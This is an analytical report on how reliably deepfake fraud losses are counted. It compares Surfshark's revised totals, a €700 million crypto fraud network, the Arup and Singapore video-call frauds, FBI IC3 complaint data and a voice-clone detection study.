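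Much of the growth comes from covering more months. The January 2026 edition gives $1.1 billion as the loss "in 2025", but its data end in September 2025. The November edition implies $1.26 billion for those same nine months. So about $160 million of the $1.42 billion that Surfshark added between January and November is a revision of months it had already counted. The other $1.26 billion belongs to the last quarter of 2025, which the January edition didn't cover.

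Late reporting probably explains the small rise from October to January, since Surfshark used the same two databases for both editions and ended both in the same month. Rounding could account for some of it. The later revision of $160 million is harder to interpret, because by November the company had also added the OECD's monitor and changed how it sorted cases.

Surfshark's figure for the last quarter of 2025 seems to have grown after its first count. The spring edition's total of $2.19 billion includes $540 million from years other than 2025. Earlier editions put losses before 2025 at about $490 million, so the remaining $50 million may be from early 2026. If so, the spring edition already covered all of 2025, and Surfshark later found another $870 million for that year.

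A few huge frauds could account for much of this. In the spring edition, Spain's $56 million put it among the ten countries with the highest losses, according to Digital Journal. In November, 23 countries had losses above $50 million, and 14 of them were in Europe. Surfshark divides the loss from an international fraud equally among the countries involved, so one very large European case would raise many countries' totals at once. Resemble AI's data for 2025 include a single consumer fraud of $700 million. If Surfshark added that fraud after the spring, it would explain most of the $870 million.

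Surfshark lowered some of its loss totals between the January and November editions, from $128 million to $83 million for 2020 to 2023 and from $360 million to $335 million for 2024. Adding a source can't lower a total, so Surfshark must also have removed cases, changed their dates or used smaller loss amounts. The revisions make growth look steeper. Losses roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025 in the January edition, but in the November edition they rose to 7.5 times the 2024 figure.

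The counts for earlier years went up instead. The mid-2025 edition had 150 incidents for 2024 and 64 for 2017 to 2023, while the November edition has 399 for 2024 and 252 for 2020 to 2023 alone. The OECD's monitor is the most likely source of many of the additions, because it collects news automatically and on a large scale. The new rules may have lowered the count for 2025. The mid-2025 edition had 580 incidents for the first six months, and the November edition has only 651 for the first nine. Unless the third quarter had just 71, Surfshark has removed or redated some of the 580.

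### Whether losses fell in 2026

According to Surfshark, losses dropped from $1.26 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $452 million, $315 million and $206 million in the first three quarters of 2026. The number of incidents was still higher than a year earlier in each of those three quarters, but the increase shrank from 47 percent in the first to 23 percent in the second and 3 percent in the third.

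Late reporting makes the most recent months look low and could produce this pattern, but the July edition shows little sign of it. If that edition covered losses up to the end of June, its total of $3.7 billion almost exactly equals the November total minus the third quarter. That would mean Surfshark made almost no net addition to the earlier quarters in four months. However, it may have removed about as much as it added, and four months is a short time for a fraud to reach court.

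A fairer comparison uses the first figures published for each year. In October 2025, three weeks after the end of September, Surfshark put losses for the first nine months of 2025 at just over $1 billion. In November 2026, about six weeks after the end of September, it put losses for the same months of 2026 at $972 million. These figures are nearly equal. The 23 percent fall appears only because the 2025 figure has increased in the year since it was first published.

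Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 figure drew on the OECD's data. News coverage can also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive more attention over time and others less. If editors lose interest in ordinary deepfake scams, recorded losses can fall even if the thefts continue.

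Surfshark's figure for losses in the first nine months of 2025 has risen by about 20–25% since it was first published. The same rise would bring the figure for the first nine months of 2026 to about $1.2 billion. Losses of $300 million in the last quarter would then bring the year's total to $1.5 billion, the figure in the November report. If last-quarter losses instead matched those of 2025, the total would be nearly $2.5 billion.

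## The €700 million investment fraud: how much of the loss was due to AI

On 4 December 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the results of an operation against a network that had laundered more than €700 million from fake cryptocurrency investments. Several outlets reported the scheme as a deepfake fraud. A compiler could attribute all, a small part or none of that money to AI, depending on the rule used. The public evidence isn't good enough to estimate AI's share.

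### What the police announced

The case began with a single fraudulent investment platform and took years to investigate. Europol's statement, reproduced in Albanian Daily News' *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million* (2025), describes two rounds of raids. On 27 October 2025, police in Cyprus, Germany and Spain arrested nine people on suspicion of laundering the proceeds, at the request of French and Belgian authorities. They seized €800,000 in bank accounts, €415,000 in cryptocurrency and €300,000 in cash, as well as expensive watches and digital devices. These sums total about €1.5 million, or 0.2 percent of €700 million, so the victims' gross and net losses were still almost the same after these seizures.

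The raids of 25 and 26 November, in Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany and Israel, targeted the advertising, including affiliate marketers, which are companies paid to bring in potential customers for someone else. According to heise online's *Cybertrading*, investigators searched 14 properties in Germany and Israel on the first day. Europol describes the two rounds together as a strike against the online crypto fraud industry. It is unclear how much of the €700 million came through these marketers.

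Europol mentions deepfakes once, saying that advertisements impersonating celebrities, politicians and news outlets have often used deepfake videos in recent years. This describes such advertisements in general, and Europol doesn't expressly say that this network used deepfakes. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, had announced the October arrests a month earlier. Eurojust's *Decisive actions against cryptocurrency scammers earning over EUR 600 million* (2025) lists the recruitment methods as social media advertising, cold calls, fake news articles and fake testimonials from celebrities or successful investors. A fake testimonial could be a deepfake video or a photograph next to an invented quotation.

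News coverage was less cautious. TechRadar's *Europol takes down crypto and laundering network worth 700 million* lists "deepfake celebrity ads" among the ways the scammers lured thousands of victims, and the headline of Finance Magnates' *Europe Busts EUR 700 Million Crypto Fraud Network* also attributes deepfake advertisements to the network. These outlets may have had other information, but they were probably paraphrasing Europol. If so, someone compiling a database from the news would find several articles that seem to confirm the deepfakes but all repeat the same general remark.

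### From the advertisement to the laundering

Frauds of this kind start with an advertisement that gets people to leave their contact details. *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, describes the usual method. A British reader might see a fabricated news story about Elon Musk, and a French reader one about the footballer Kylian Mbappé. The story leads to a page about a "crypto robot" that supposedly trades automatically, and the marketers sell fraudulent brokers the details of anyone who signs up. Qurium, an organisation that investigates online manipulation, reports in *The show must go on, not!* that it and its media partners found cloned news sites and deepfake promotional videos in similar schemes.

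In the €700 million case, the network ran dozens of fake trading platforms. Call centre staff phoned victims repeatedly, and the platforms showed inflated profits to get the victims to pay in more. The Maltese police identified four victims, who lost €493,750 between them. According to Malta Police's *Maltese Police play important role in Europol international operation* (2025), fake financial advisers got these victims to hand over personal documents and use remote-access tools, which let another person operate a computer from a distance. The victims paid by bank transfer, credit card and cryptocurrency. The network then moved the stolen cryptocurrency across several blockchains and exchanges to hide where it came from.

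The sources report AI-made media in only one of these steps, the advertisement. The callers could have used cloned voices, but they had little reason to, since the victims didn't know the "advisers" and expected no particular voice.

The four Maltese victims lost an average of about €123,000. At that average, a total loss of €700 million would mean about 5,700 victims, which fits Europol's "thousands". Hardly anyone pays that much because of one advertisement, so much of the persuasion must have happened on the telephone.

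### Whether this is Resemble AI's largest case

The largest consumer fraud in Resemble AI's data for 2025 cost $700 million, about half of the losses the company documented that year. Resemble AI does not name the case on the report's public page. The European network matches the case in year, type and approximate size, but €700 million was worth roughly $816 million at the time, according to PaymentsJournal's *European Authorities Uncover Crypto Investment Scam Syndicate*.

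The European case could easily yield a figure of $700 million in two ways. A writer could copy the €700 million figure and change the currency sign, as TechRadar did when it wrote of a "$700M" network. Or a writer could start from Eurojust's lower figure of €600 million, which The Hacker News' *European Authorities Dismantle €600 Million Crypto Fraud Network in Global Sweep* (2025) converts to about $688 million.

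The timing also fits. Surfshark, which uses Resemble AI's data, puts deepfake fraud losses at $1.26 billion for the last quarter of 2025, when both agencies made their announcements. A $700 million fraud would account for more than half of that. But another large fraud that quarter could have raised the total just as much. The number 700 also appears in VOI's *Deepfake Losses Reach IDR 700 Billion*, where an Indonesian deputy minister cites losses of 700 billion rupiah (only about $40 million) from AI-enabled fraud. The European network is the most likely candidate for Resemble AI's largest case, but the match is unconfirmed.

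### Counting the whole sum

The simplest rule is to count everything victims lost in any fraud where a deepfake appeared. It requires only a report that someone used a deepfake and a figure for the loss. The OECD's software seems to apply this rule to the fraud run from Tbilisi. *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* (OECD, 2025) classifies the event as harm directly caused by AI, on the grounds that fake celebrity endorsements were "pivotal" in deceiving the victims.

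A Spanish case meets this rule's standard of evidence. Police arrested six people over a fraud that took €19 million from 208 victims, and AI Incident Database's *Six arrested for AI-powered investment scams that stole $20 million* (2025) states that the group used AI tools to generate its deepfake advertisements. For the European network, a compiler who accepts the press reports would count €700 million, but one who requires a police statement that this network used deepfakes would count nothing.

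The main argument for the whole-sum rule is that it is the only one of the three rules that a compiler can apply to news reports. Two people who apply it to the same articles should also reach the same total. Another argument is causal. Europol calls the personal data collected through manipulated advertising crucial to the whole crypto fraud industry, because the call centre needs phone numbers to reach victims.

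But the fraud would also have failed without the call centre or without a way to launder the money, so by the same reasoning each of them caused the entire loss. Europol considers manipulated advertising crucial, and only some of that advertising is deepfakes. Under the whole-sum rule, one deepfake among a thousand ordinary advertisements adds as much to the total as a thousand deepfakes would.

The whole-sum rule can also produce a false trend. As deepfakes become routine in fraudulent advertising, more investment fraud will count as deepfake fraud, and the total will rise even if victims lose no more than before. The rule is a reasonable measure of the money people lose in frauds that involve deepfakes, but it doesn't show how much of that loss the deepfakes caused.

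### Counting only victims of deepfake advertisements

A narrower rule counts only the losses of people who came to the fraud through a deepfake advertisement, not through a cold call or a fake article. If the counted losses were 30 percent of the total, a figure invented for illustration, this rule would attribute €210 million of the €700 million to AI.

To apply it, an investigator would have to know which advertisement brought in each victim, whether that advertisement was a deepfake and how much the victim lost. Some of this information may exist. Affiliate marketers generally track which customers they bring in, because their pay depends on it, and *Eurojust Confirms Cyprus Role in €700 Million Crypto Fraud Probe* reports that investigators seized large amounts of digital data. But neither Europol nor Eurojust breaks down the victims by advertisement, and the Maltese police do not say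 how the four victims in their case first heard of the scheme.

News reports are a poor substitute. Surfshark found that no platform was named for 171 of 438 deepfake frauds that began on social media, and these cases accounted for 61 percent of the money lost. A reporter who doesn't know which platform the victim used is unlikely to know which advertisement the victim saw. Even complete records would leave some doubtful cases, such as a victim who ignored a deepfake one week and clicked on an ordinary fake article the next.

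### Counting only the extra loss

The strictest rule counts only what victims would not have lost if the fraudsters had used ordinary advertisements. Let *L* be the total loss, *s* the share lost by people who came through deepfake advertisements, and *r* the fraction of that share that ordinary advertisements would have brought in anyway. The loss due to deepfakes is then

*s* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

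With *L* at €700 million, *s* at 30 percent and *r* at 70 percent, the result is €63 million, or 9 percent of the total. The 70 percent is also invented. The calculation includes the full loss of any victim who would have ignored an ordinary advertisement, including every later deposit that the callers talked them into, so it does not have to divide that loss between the video and the telephone calls.

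Measuring *r* would require comparing the eventual losses of two similar groups of people, one shown deepfake advertisements and the other shown ordinary ones. The marketers may have made such comparisons, but none is public for this case.

Ordinary fakes can clearly work, so *r* is probably well above zero. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of fraudulent articles with made-up interviews in which famous people such as Roger Federer recommend an investment, which require no deepfake. HSG Focus' *Millions defrauded with fake advertising* cites a Swiss survey in which investment fraud had affected one person in twelve in 2022. Surfshark found only 41 deepfake incidents of any kind worldwide for that year. Some of the Swiss respondents may have lost nothing, and the press surely missed many deepfakes, but investment fraud was evidently common before deepfakes were. These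 figures don't show how many more people a convincing video would bring in.

### Laundered money and stolen money

All three rules start from the amount victims lost, but Europol's €700 million is the amount the network laundered. Stahie (2025), in *€700 million Crypto Scam Using Deepfakes Dismantled in Europe*, conflates the two, writing of €700 million "in damages". Riehle (2026), in *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled*, more carefully describes the sum as illicit funds that the network processed.

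The laundered amount could be higher than the losses. Pazouros and Laou report that the network also promoted illegal online casinos, so some of the money may have come from gamblers. Investigators who trace funds through several exchanges can also count the same money twice. But some victims paid by bank transfer or card, and a total based on cryptocurrency would miss those payments unless the network later converted them to cryptocurrency.

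Eurojust reports that more than €600 million was taken from victims and about €600 million was laundered. The Cypriot newspaper Politis had put the fraud at more than €700 million before Eurojust's announcement, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily reflect new discoveries in the November raids. Eurojust's figure of more than €600 million is better for a tally of losses because it measures what victims lost.

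### Which year the loss belongs to

Europol doesn't say when the fraud began or how much the network took each year, so a tally can assign the loss to a year only by the date of the news reports. That would put the whole amount in 2025, the year of the arrests, although the investigation had been under way for years.

Even the year of the police action can be ambiguous. Eurojust's *International investment fraud scheme dismantled* describes a smaller fraud, with losses of more than €4 million, in which seven arrests followed earlier arrests and searches in 2022 and 2025. Someone compiling cases from the news could enter that fraud under any of three dates.

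A scheme that became news in 2026 matters more for the November report. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* (2026) describes a network in Sofia that used deepfakes of well-known people to sell fake dietary supplements and took in more than €240 million. The entry dates from May 2026, but the scheme had been active since 2019. If the income was spread evenly, only about €12 million came in 2026. The early income probably owed little to deepfakes, since Surfshark found just 22 deepfake incidents worldwide for 2020.

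€240 million is about $280 million at the exchange rate PaymentsJournal used. If the November report includes this scheme and counts the whole sum in the year the scheme was in the news, it would make up nearly a fifth of the $1.5 billion the report gives for 2026, even though victims probably paid most of that money in earlier years.

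## Arup and a Singapore company: two frauds by video call

Fraudsters posing as executives on video calls took about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024 and about $499,000 from a multinational company in Singapore in March 2025. Police say both calls used deepfakes, so the evidence of AI is much stronger than in the €700 million investment fraud. Police froze all the Singapore company's money within two days of the payment, but it is unclear whether Arup got any of its money back.

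### Arup: 15 transfers in about a week

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The message appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside. He joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and over about a week he sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers.

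He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. The police received a report on 29 January, and by then all the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

In June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary told a legislator that the police believed the fraudsters had downloaded public clips of the finance chief and used them to make the video in advance (Hong Kong Government, *Combating frauds involving deepfake*). Because it was a recording, the people on screen couldn't respond to anything the employee said. The fake finance chief gave some payment instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest by instant message.

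A senior police officer, Baron Chan, said in February that the clips came from YouTube and that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. In May an Arup spokesperson confirmed that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images".

Other details are less certain. The Standard reports that the call involved four to six staff and that the fake finance chief ended it in a hurry, which fits the police account that the call was a recording. Official accounts disagree about how the fraudsters first made contact. The Hong Kong government describes a phishing email, but a Macao Government warning describes a text message.

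Police had made no arrests by May 2024, when the press named Arup as the victim, according to Building Design's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong*. The investigation was still open in June. It is unclear whether anyone has faced charges since.

In its accounts, Arup (2024) put the total cost of the fraud at £25.4 million, including associated costs, but did not show how much money came back. At the exchange rate of the time, HK$200 million was about £20 million, so roughly £5 million seems to have gone on other costs, such as the outside experts who investigated the fraud. If Arup had already recovered some of the stolen money, those other costs must have been higher than that.

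Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the next year list no further cost for the fraud. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* describes the matter as resolved, but that doesn't mean the police found the money.

The total of £25.4 million (about $32 million) is also easy to confuse with the $25.6 million that the employee sent. A tally of direct losses should use the $25.6 million.

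### Singapore: one transfer and a second demand

*Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of the Singapore case. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the company's chief financial officer messaged its finance director on WhatsApp about restructuring the regional business. The impostor told the director to join a video conference two days later and to contact a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer then called, stressed that the project was confidential and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement.

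The next day the fraudsters brought the conference forward to that day, which left less time for checking. On Zoom the director saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent more than $499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. That account belonged to a money mule, someone who lets criminals move stolen money through their account. The fraudsters sent more than $494,000 of the money on to Hong Kong.

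On 27 March they asked for another $1.4 million. The director became suspicious and alerted HSBC, which immediately told the police. By 28 March the Hong Kong police had frozen the full amount sent there, and the Singapore police had seized the remaining $5,000 or so. The police statement's headline describes the money as recovered, but the text mentions only the freezing and seizure, so it is unclear when the company got it back.

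### Why the employees paid

| | Arup | Singapore company |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Message from a fake finance chief | WhatsApp contact from a fake finance chief |
| Cover story | Secret transaction | Confidential restructuring |
| Payments | 15, over about a week | 1 |
| How the fraud came to light | Employee checked with head office | Fraudsters demanded more money |
| Bank or police alerted | By 29 January, after the last payment | The day after the payment |
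| Money frozen | Unclear | All of it |

In both cases the fraudsters also gave the employee a reason not to discuss the payment with colleagues. The Singapore director had a lawyer's call and a signed agreement before he saw any video. At Arup the fraudsters used fake signatures, voices and images, according to the chair's foreword to Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025). The purpose of the signatures is unclear, but forged approvals could have made the payments look authorised.

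Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The criminals hadn't broken into any of the firm's systems. Arup's later accounts also attribute the fraud to social engineering, and their note on its cost doesn't mention AI. A compiler who relied on that note alone would leave one of the best-known deepfake frauds out of the count.

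Similar frauds have succeeded with no reported use of AI. In April 2026 the chief executive of a company in Singapore took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters, who told him to take charge of an acquisition. The company paid out $36.3 million, much more than Arup lost. The Singapore Police Force (2026) doesn't mention a deepfake in its account of the call. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes how a senior director at a multinational sent HK$134 million (about $17 million) to criminals posing as her chief executive, and it doesn't mention AI either.

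The caller in April may have cloned the chairman's voice without anyone noticing. But if these two frauds worked without AI, the Arup and Singapore frauds might have worked without it too. The deepfake may have mattered more at Arup, where the employee had doubts before he paid. The public accounts don't explain why he set those doubts aside, so we can only guess whether the video was the reason.

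### Checks that interrupt the fraud

The simplest check is to end the call and phone the executive on a number the company already has. This works however convincing the fake is. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, and the chief executive in the April 2026 case did so by asking the real chairman, but in both cases the money had already left. A company that phones first and pays nothing rarely makes the news, so these cases can't show how many frauds the check prevents.

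A demand for secrecy discourages this call, so the rule has to cover confidential payments too, and junior staff need to know that nobody will punish them for phoning the boss. The Singapore police advise companies to set up procedures for verifying video calls and to confirm sudden or urgent payment instructions directly through established channels.

Many companies also require a second person to approve large payments, but the April 2026 case shows how this can fail. The chief executive believed the story and told his chief financial officer to arrange the money. The instruction was real, so calling the chief executive to confirm it would not have exposed the fraud. A second approver has to confirm the request with the person who supposedly first made it, in this case the chairman.

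The Hong Kong police also suggest asking the other person to turn their head during the call and watching for oddities in the picture. This would probably have exposed the recording at Arup, which could not respond to a request. It is less reliable against a live deepfake. Greig made one of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, and although he found it unconvincing, a practised fraudster with newer tools could do much better. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, also passes on police advice to agree on a secret code word in advance. A code word doesn't depend on spotting flaws in the picture, but it fails if the fraudsters learn it.

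Once a company has paid, reporting the fraud quickly matters most. In September 2024 an employee of an investment banking firm in Singapore received payment instructions from a fake chief executive. The firm went to the police the next day, and within a week US authorities had intercepted more than $5 million, according to the Singapore Police Force (2024). The director in the 2025 case also raised the alarm within about a day. At Arup the payments continued for about a week, so the fraudsters had much more time to move the first of them.

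These examples probably make recovery look easier than it is, because police forces like to publicise their successes. In May 2026, for instance, the Singapore Police Force announced the recovery of money from another business email fraud in *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million* (2026). Companies that reported just as quickly but recovered nothing are less likely to appear in a press release.

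Luck also played a part in the 2025 case. The director became suspicious only because the fraudsters asked for more money. If they had stopped at $499,000, he might not have noticed for weeks.

### Deepfake calls in 2026

The $129 million company fraud from the first section became public in 2026, but the thefts allegedly began in 2024. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, describes it as a deepfake scheme. The three men have been charged but not convicted.

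In May 2026 the Singapore police confirmed a fraud that is closer to the two video-call cases, although the victim was a business professional rather than a company's finance department. He joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of Singapore's prime minister and other officials, according to the Singapore Police Force (2026). He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the fraudsters promised that the government would reimburse him within 15 business days. He transferred at least S$4.9 million before he became suspicious, contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet and realised that it was a scam.

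### Gross and net losses in a tally

The Arup and Singapore payments are both direct losses under a gross rule, but under a net rule the Singapore payment counts as zero once the company has its money back. The April 2026 fraud falls between these two cases because police seized $9.7 million in Singapore and more than $11.1 million in Hong Kong, according to Mothership (2026).

| Fraud | Gross loss | Frozen or seized | Net loss if all of that is returned |
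|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | $25.6 million | Unclear | Up to $25.6 million |
| Singapore company, March 2025 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Singapore company, April 2026 (no AI reported) | $36.3 million | $20.8 million | $15.5 million |

If Arup recovered nothing, the choice of rule changes the combined loss from the two deepfake frauds by only 2 percent, from $26.1 million to $25.6 million. With the third fraud included, the total falls by a third, from $62.4 million to $41.1 million. The effect on a tally therefore depends mostly on how much money was recovered from the largest thefts, and follow-up news on those can be scarce.

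A compiler who works from headlines may not apply either rule consistently. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025) suggests that the full amount was lost, while Lee's *Finance director nearly loses $670k to scammers using deepfakes*, about the same fraud, suggests that nothing was. Lee's headline also doesn't specify Singapore dollars, and anyone who assumed US dollars would overstate the payment by about a third.

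The Arup fraud could also enter a database twice. In February 2024 the police described an unnamed multinational that had lost HK$200 million, and the press did not identify it as Arup until May. Software that groups articles by date and wording could treat the two rounds of news as separate frauds. Surfshark attributes $363 million of losses, 9 percent of its total, to video calls. A duplicate Arup entry would make up about 7 percent of that $363 million.

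Police figures can be much lower than private ones. Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. Besides the Arup fraud, these were a loan fraud involving HK$200,000 and a fake video conference that cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. The legislator who asked about them cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of 2024. The police recorded one case from that quarter. The study may have counted attempts to pass identity checks, most of which are never reported to the police.

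The Singapore police reported losses of S$69.3 million in the cases they investigated during a 2026 crackdown and S$34.9 million seized, according to Stomp's *Over 130 arrested in Singapore in crackdown on transnational scams*. Publishing both sums avoids a choice between gross and net losses. The private tallies are less clear. Resemble AI's term "direct losses" could mean either. Surfshark once included "potential losses" from loan applications in Indonesia, which suggests that it doesn't consistently subtract money that victims kept or got back.

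If the November report's $1.5 billion is a gross figure, and victims recovered the same share as in the April 2026 fraud, their net loss would be about $640 million. The real loss would probably be well above that, because the Singapore police presented the April case as one of their successes.

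## FBI complaints that mention AI: more than 22,000 in 2025

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The number of complaints is about fifteen times the November report's 1,500 incidents, but the losses are only 60 percent of its $1.5 billion. The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, whether or not anyone has established that a criminal used it.

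### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. According to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who believes such a crime has affected them can file a complaint, including people outside the United States, and one person can file for another.

IC3's seven-part online form asks victims for their own details, the payments they made and whatever they know about the criminal, then for a description of what happened in up to 3,500 characters. None of the questions mentions AI, so victims usually have to bring it up themselves. Knowingly giving false information is a crime, which may discourage lies, but victims can still make honest mistakes.

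Analysts then review complaints "as appropriate" and assign each one a crime type and an adjusted loss. A complaint can have only one crime type but can also have a descriptor such as "cryptocurrency" or "AI related". The FBI defines "AI related" to mean that the reported information refers to artificial intelligence. It doesn't say whether analysts add this label by hand or software searches for certain words.

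The definition covers complaints about cloned voices. Read literally, it also covers a complaint about a fake investment platform that advertised an "AI trading bot", even if the criminals never used AI, or about an AI program that a customer paid for but never received. It might not cover a complaint from a mother who writes only that the caller sounded exactly like her son.

The analysts have little means of checking. IC3 accepts no attachments, so they can't listen to a recording of the call. It passes complaints to other agencies, which decide whether to pursue them, and doesn't investigate crimes itself. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman he had met online. He said that he tried to report it to his local police and the FBI but that nothing came of it.

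The number of complaints can also exceed the number of victims. Nobody can cancel or amend a complaint, so a victim who remembers something new has to file another one. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but it warns that some people may appear in the count more than once.

### What the complaints are about

AI-related complaints made up 2.2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints that IC3 received in 2025 and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses. Their mean loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference is because investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses with or without AI, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints.

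| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Losses | Mean per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
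| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Other listed types | 5,090 | $75.2 million | $15,000 |
| No type listed | 8,868 | $94.8 million | $11,000 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. The mean loss of $40,000 per complaint is probably far from the typical loss, as is the November report's mean of $1 million. The $40,000 mean also includes complaints in which the victim lost nothing.

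The last row of the table is the difference between the FBI's total and the sum of its crime types. Two fifths of the AI-related complaints are missing from the breakdown, although the FBI says an analyst can add the AI label only after choosing a crime type. The breakdown for all crime has a similar gap, leaving out about a quarter of the complaints but only 3 percent of the losses. The missing complaints may therefore be mostly minor ones that nobody classified.

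That can't be the whole explanation, because the FBI also gives two different figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. Its section on AI lists 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, while its section on cryptocurrency lists 8,712 with losses of $742 million. The breakdown by crime type may come from an earlier or incomplete copy of the data, in which case the $632 million for investment fraud is probably too low.

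Some losses may be counted twice. Criminals often approach people who have already lost money and offer to recover it for a fee. The FBI warns that victims of these recovery scams may include the original loss when they report the second fraud. If they had already reported the first fraud, the original loss would be counted again unless an analyst noticed the overlap.

It is also unclear whether an "adjusted" loss is gross or net. The FBI helped freeze $679 million for victims of all kinds of online crime in 2025. That is about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion total, so the distinction would make little difference overall, though it could matter more for business email compromise.

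### Why the FBI has more cases but less money

The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involves a much smaller loss than the average incident in the November report. The November report's mean of $1 million per incident equals the losses from 25 average complaints. If each of the 1,500 incidents were a scheme that produced 25 such complaints, the total would be 37,500 complaints. The two counts could therefore describe a similar amount of crime, although nothing in the November claim confirms that its incidents are schemes.

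Small losses also get into the FBI's data much more easily than into a database built from news reports. Few newspapers would cover an extortion attempt that cost the victim $1,700, but anyone can report one to IC3 in a few minutes.

Many of the complaints also fall outside the November claim. Some concern harassment (763) or threats of violence (95), which aren't fraud. In others the AI produced only text. The FBI describes chatbots writing official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name and scripts for people with fake dating profiles, and neither requires a fake voice or face.

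The FBI doesn't separate text from audio and video, but the crime types give some idea of how many complaints could involve audio or video. Apart from investment fraud, impersonation by voice or video seems most likely in business email compromise, false relationships, employment fraud and government impersonation. These four types account for 1,712 AI-related complaints and $69 million in losses. Even if every complaint involved a deepfake, the losses would be less than a twentieth of the November report's $1.5 billion.

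The FBI's closest figure for cloned voices is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams. It isn't entirely clear whether this covers only calls in which someone suspected AI.

A large total for deepfake fraud in the FBI's data would therefore have to come mostly from investment fraud, where the role of audio and video is hard to judge. The FBI says that fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient, and that fake investment clubs use AI-made videos and voices of celebrities and executives. Investment clubs account for about 1,600 complaints and $160 million, including cases without AI. Other investment frauds use deepfakes too, so the $160 million is not an upper limit, but it suggests that a good part of the $632 million may have involved only text.

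Even if all $893 million in AI losses reported to the FBI had involved audio or video, the November report's total would still be $600 million higher. Losses may have grown between 2025 and 2026, but geography probably explains more of the gap. People in more than 200 countries filed complaints with IC3 in 2025, but those from outside the United States accounted for less than 8 percent of all losses. Most victims of the European investment network, which took about $688 million, probably never contacted the FBI.

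The FBI's count may also miss some thefts from companies. It recorded $30.3 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise in 2025, and a single theft the size of Arup's would nearly double that. A company may report to its local police or an FBI field office instead of IC3, or describe the fraud without mentioning AI, as Arup did in the note to its accounts.

Not everyone who loses money files a complaint, either. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's by the same multiple. The federation therefore seems to have scaled up the FBI's number to account for unreported fraud, and its estimate has the same labelling problems.

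### Clones that victims miss and clones they imagine

Victims can miss a fake or wrongly suspect one, and the FBI emphasises the fakes they miss. Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, compared with $632 million in complaints that mention AI, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI, so these two figures can't show how many fakes victims miss.

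Experiments with cloned voices give a better idea of how common both mistakes might be. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 people in the United States and cloned their voices with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using just two of each speaker's recordings. The researchers then tested 604 listeners in two groups.

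The first group of 304 heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices might be AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent.

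The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The listeners correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices.

Listeners did somewhat better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But they note that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, and someone who has just heard that a relative is in jail may pay it much less attention.

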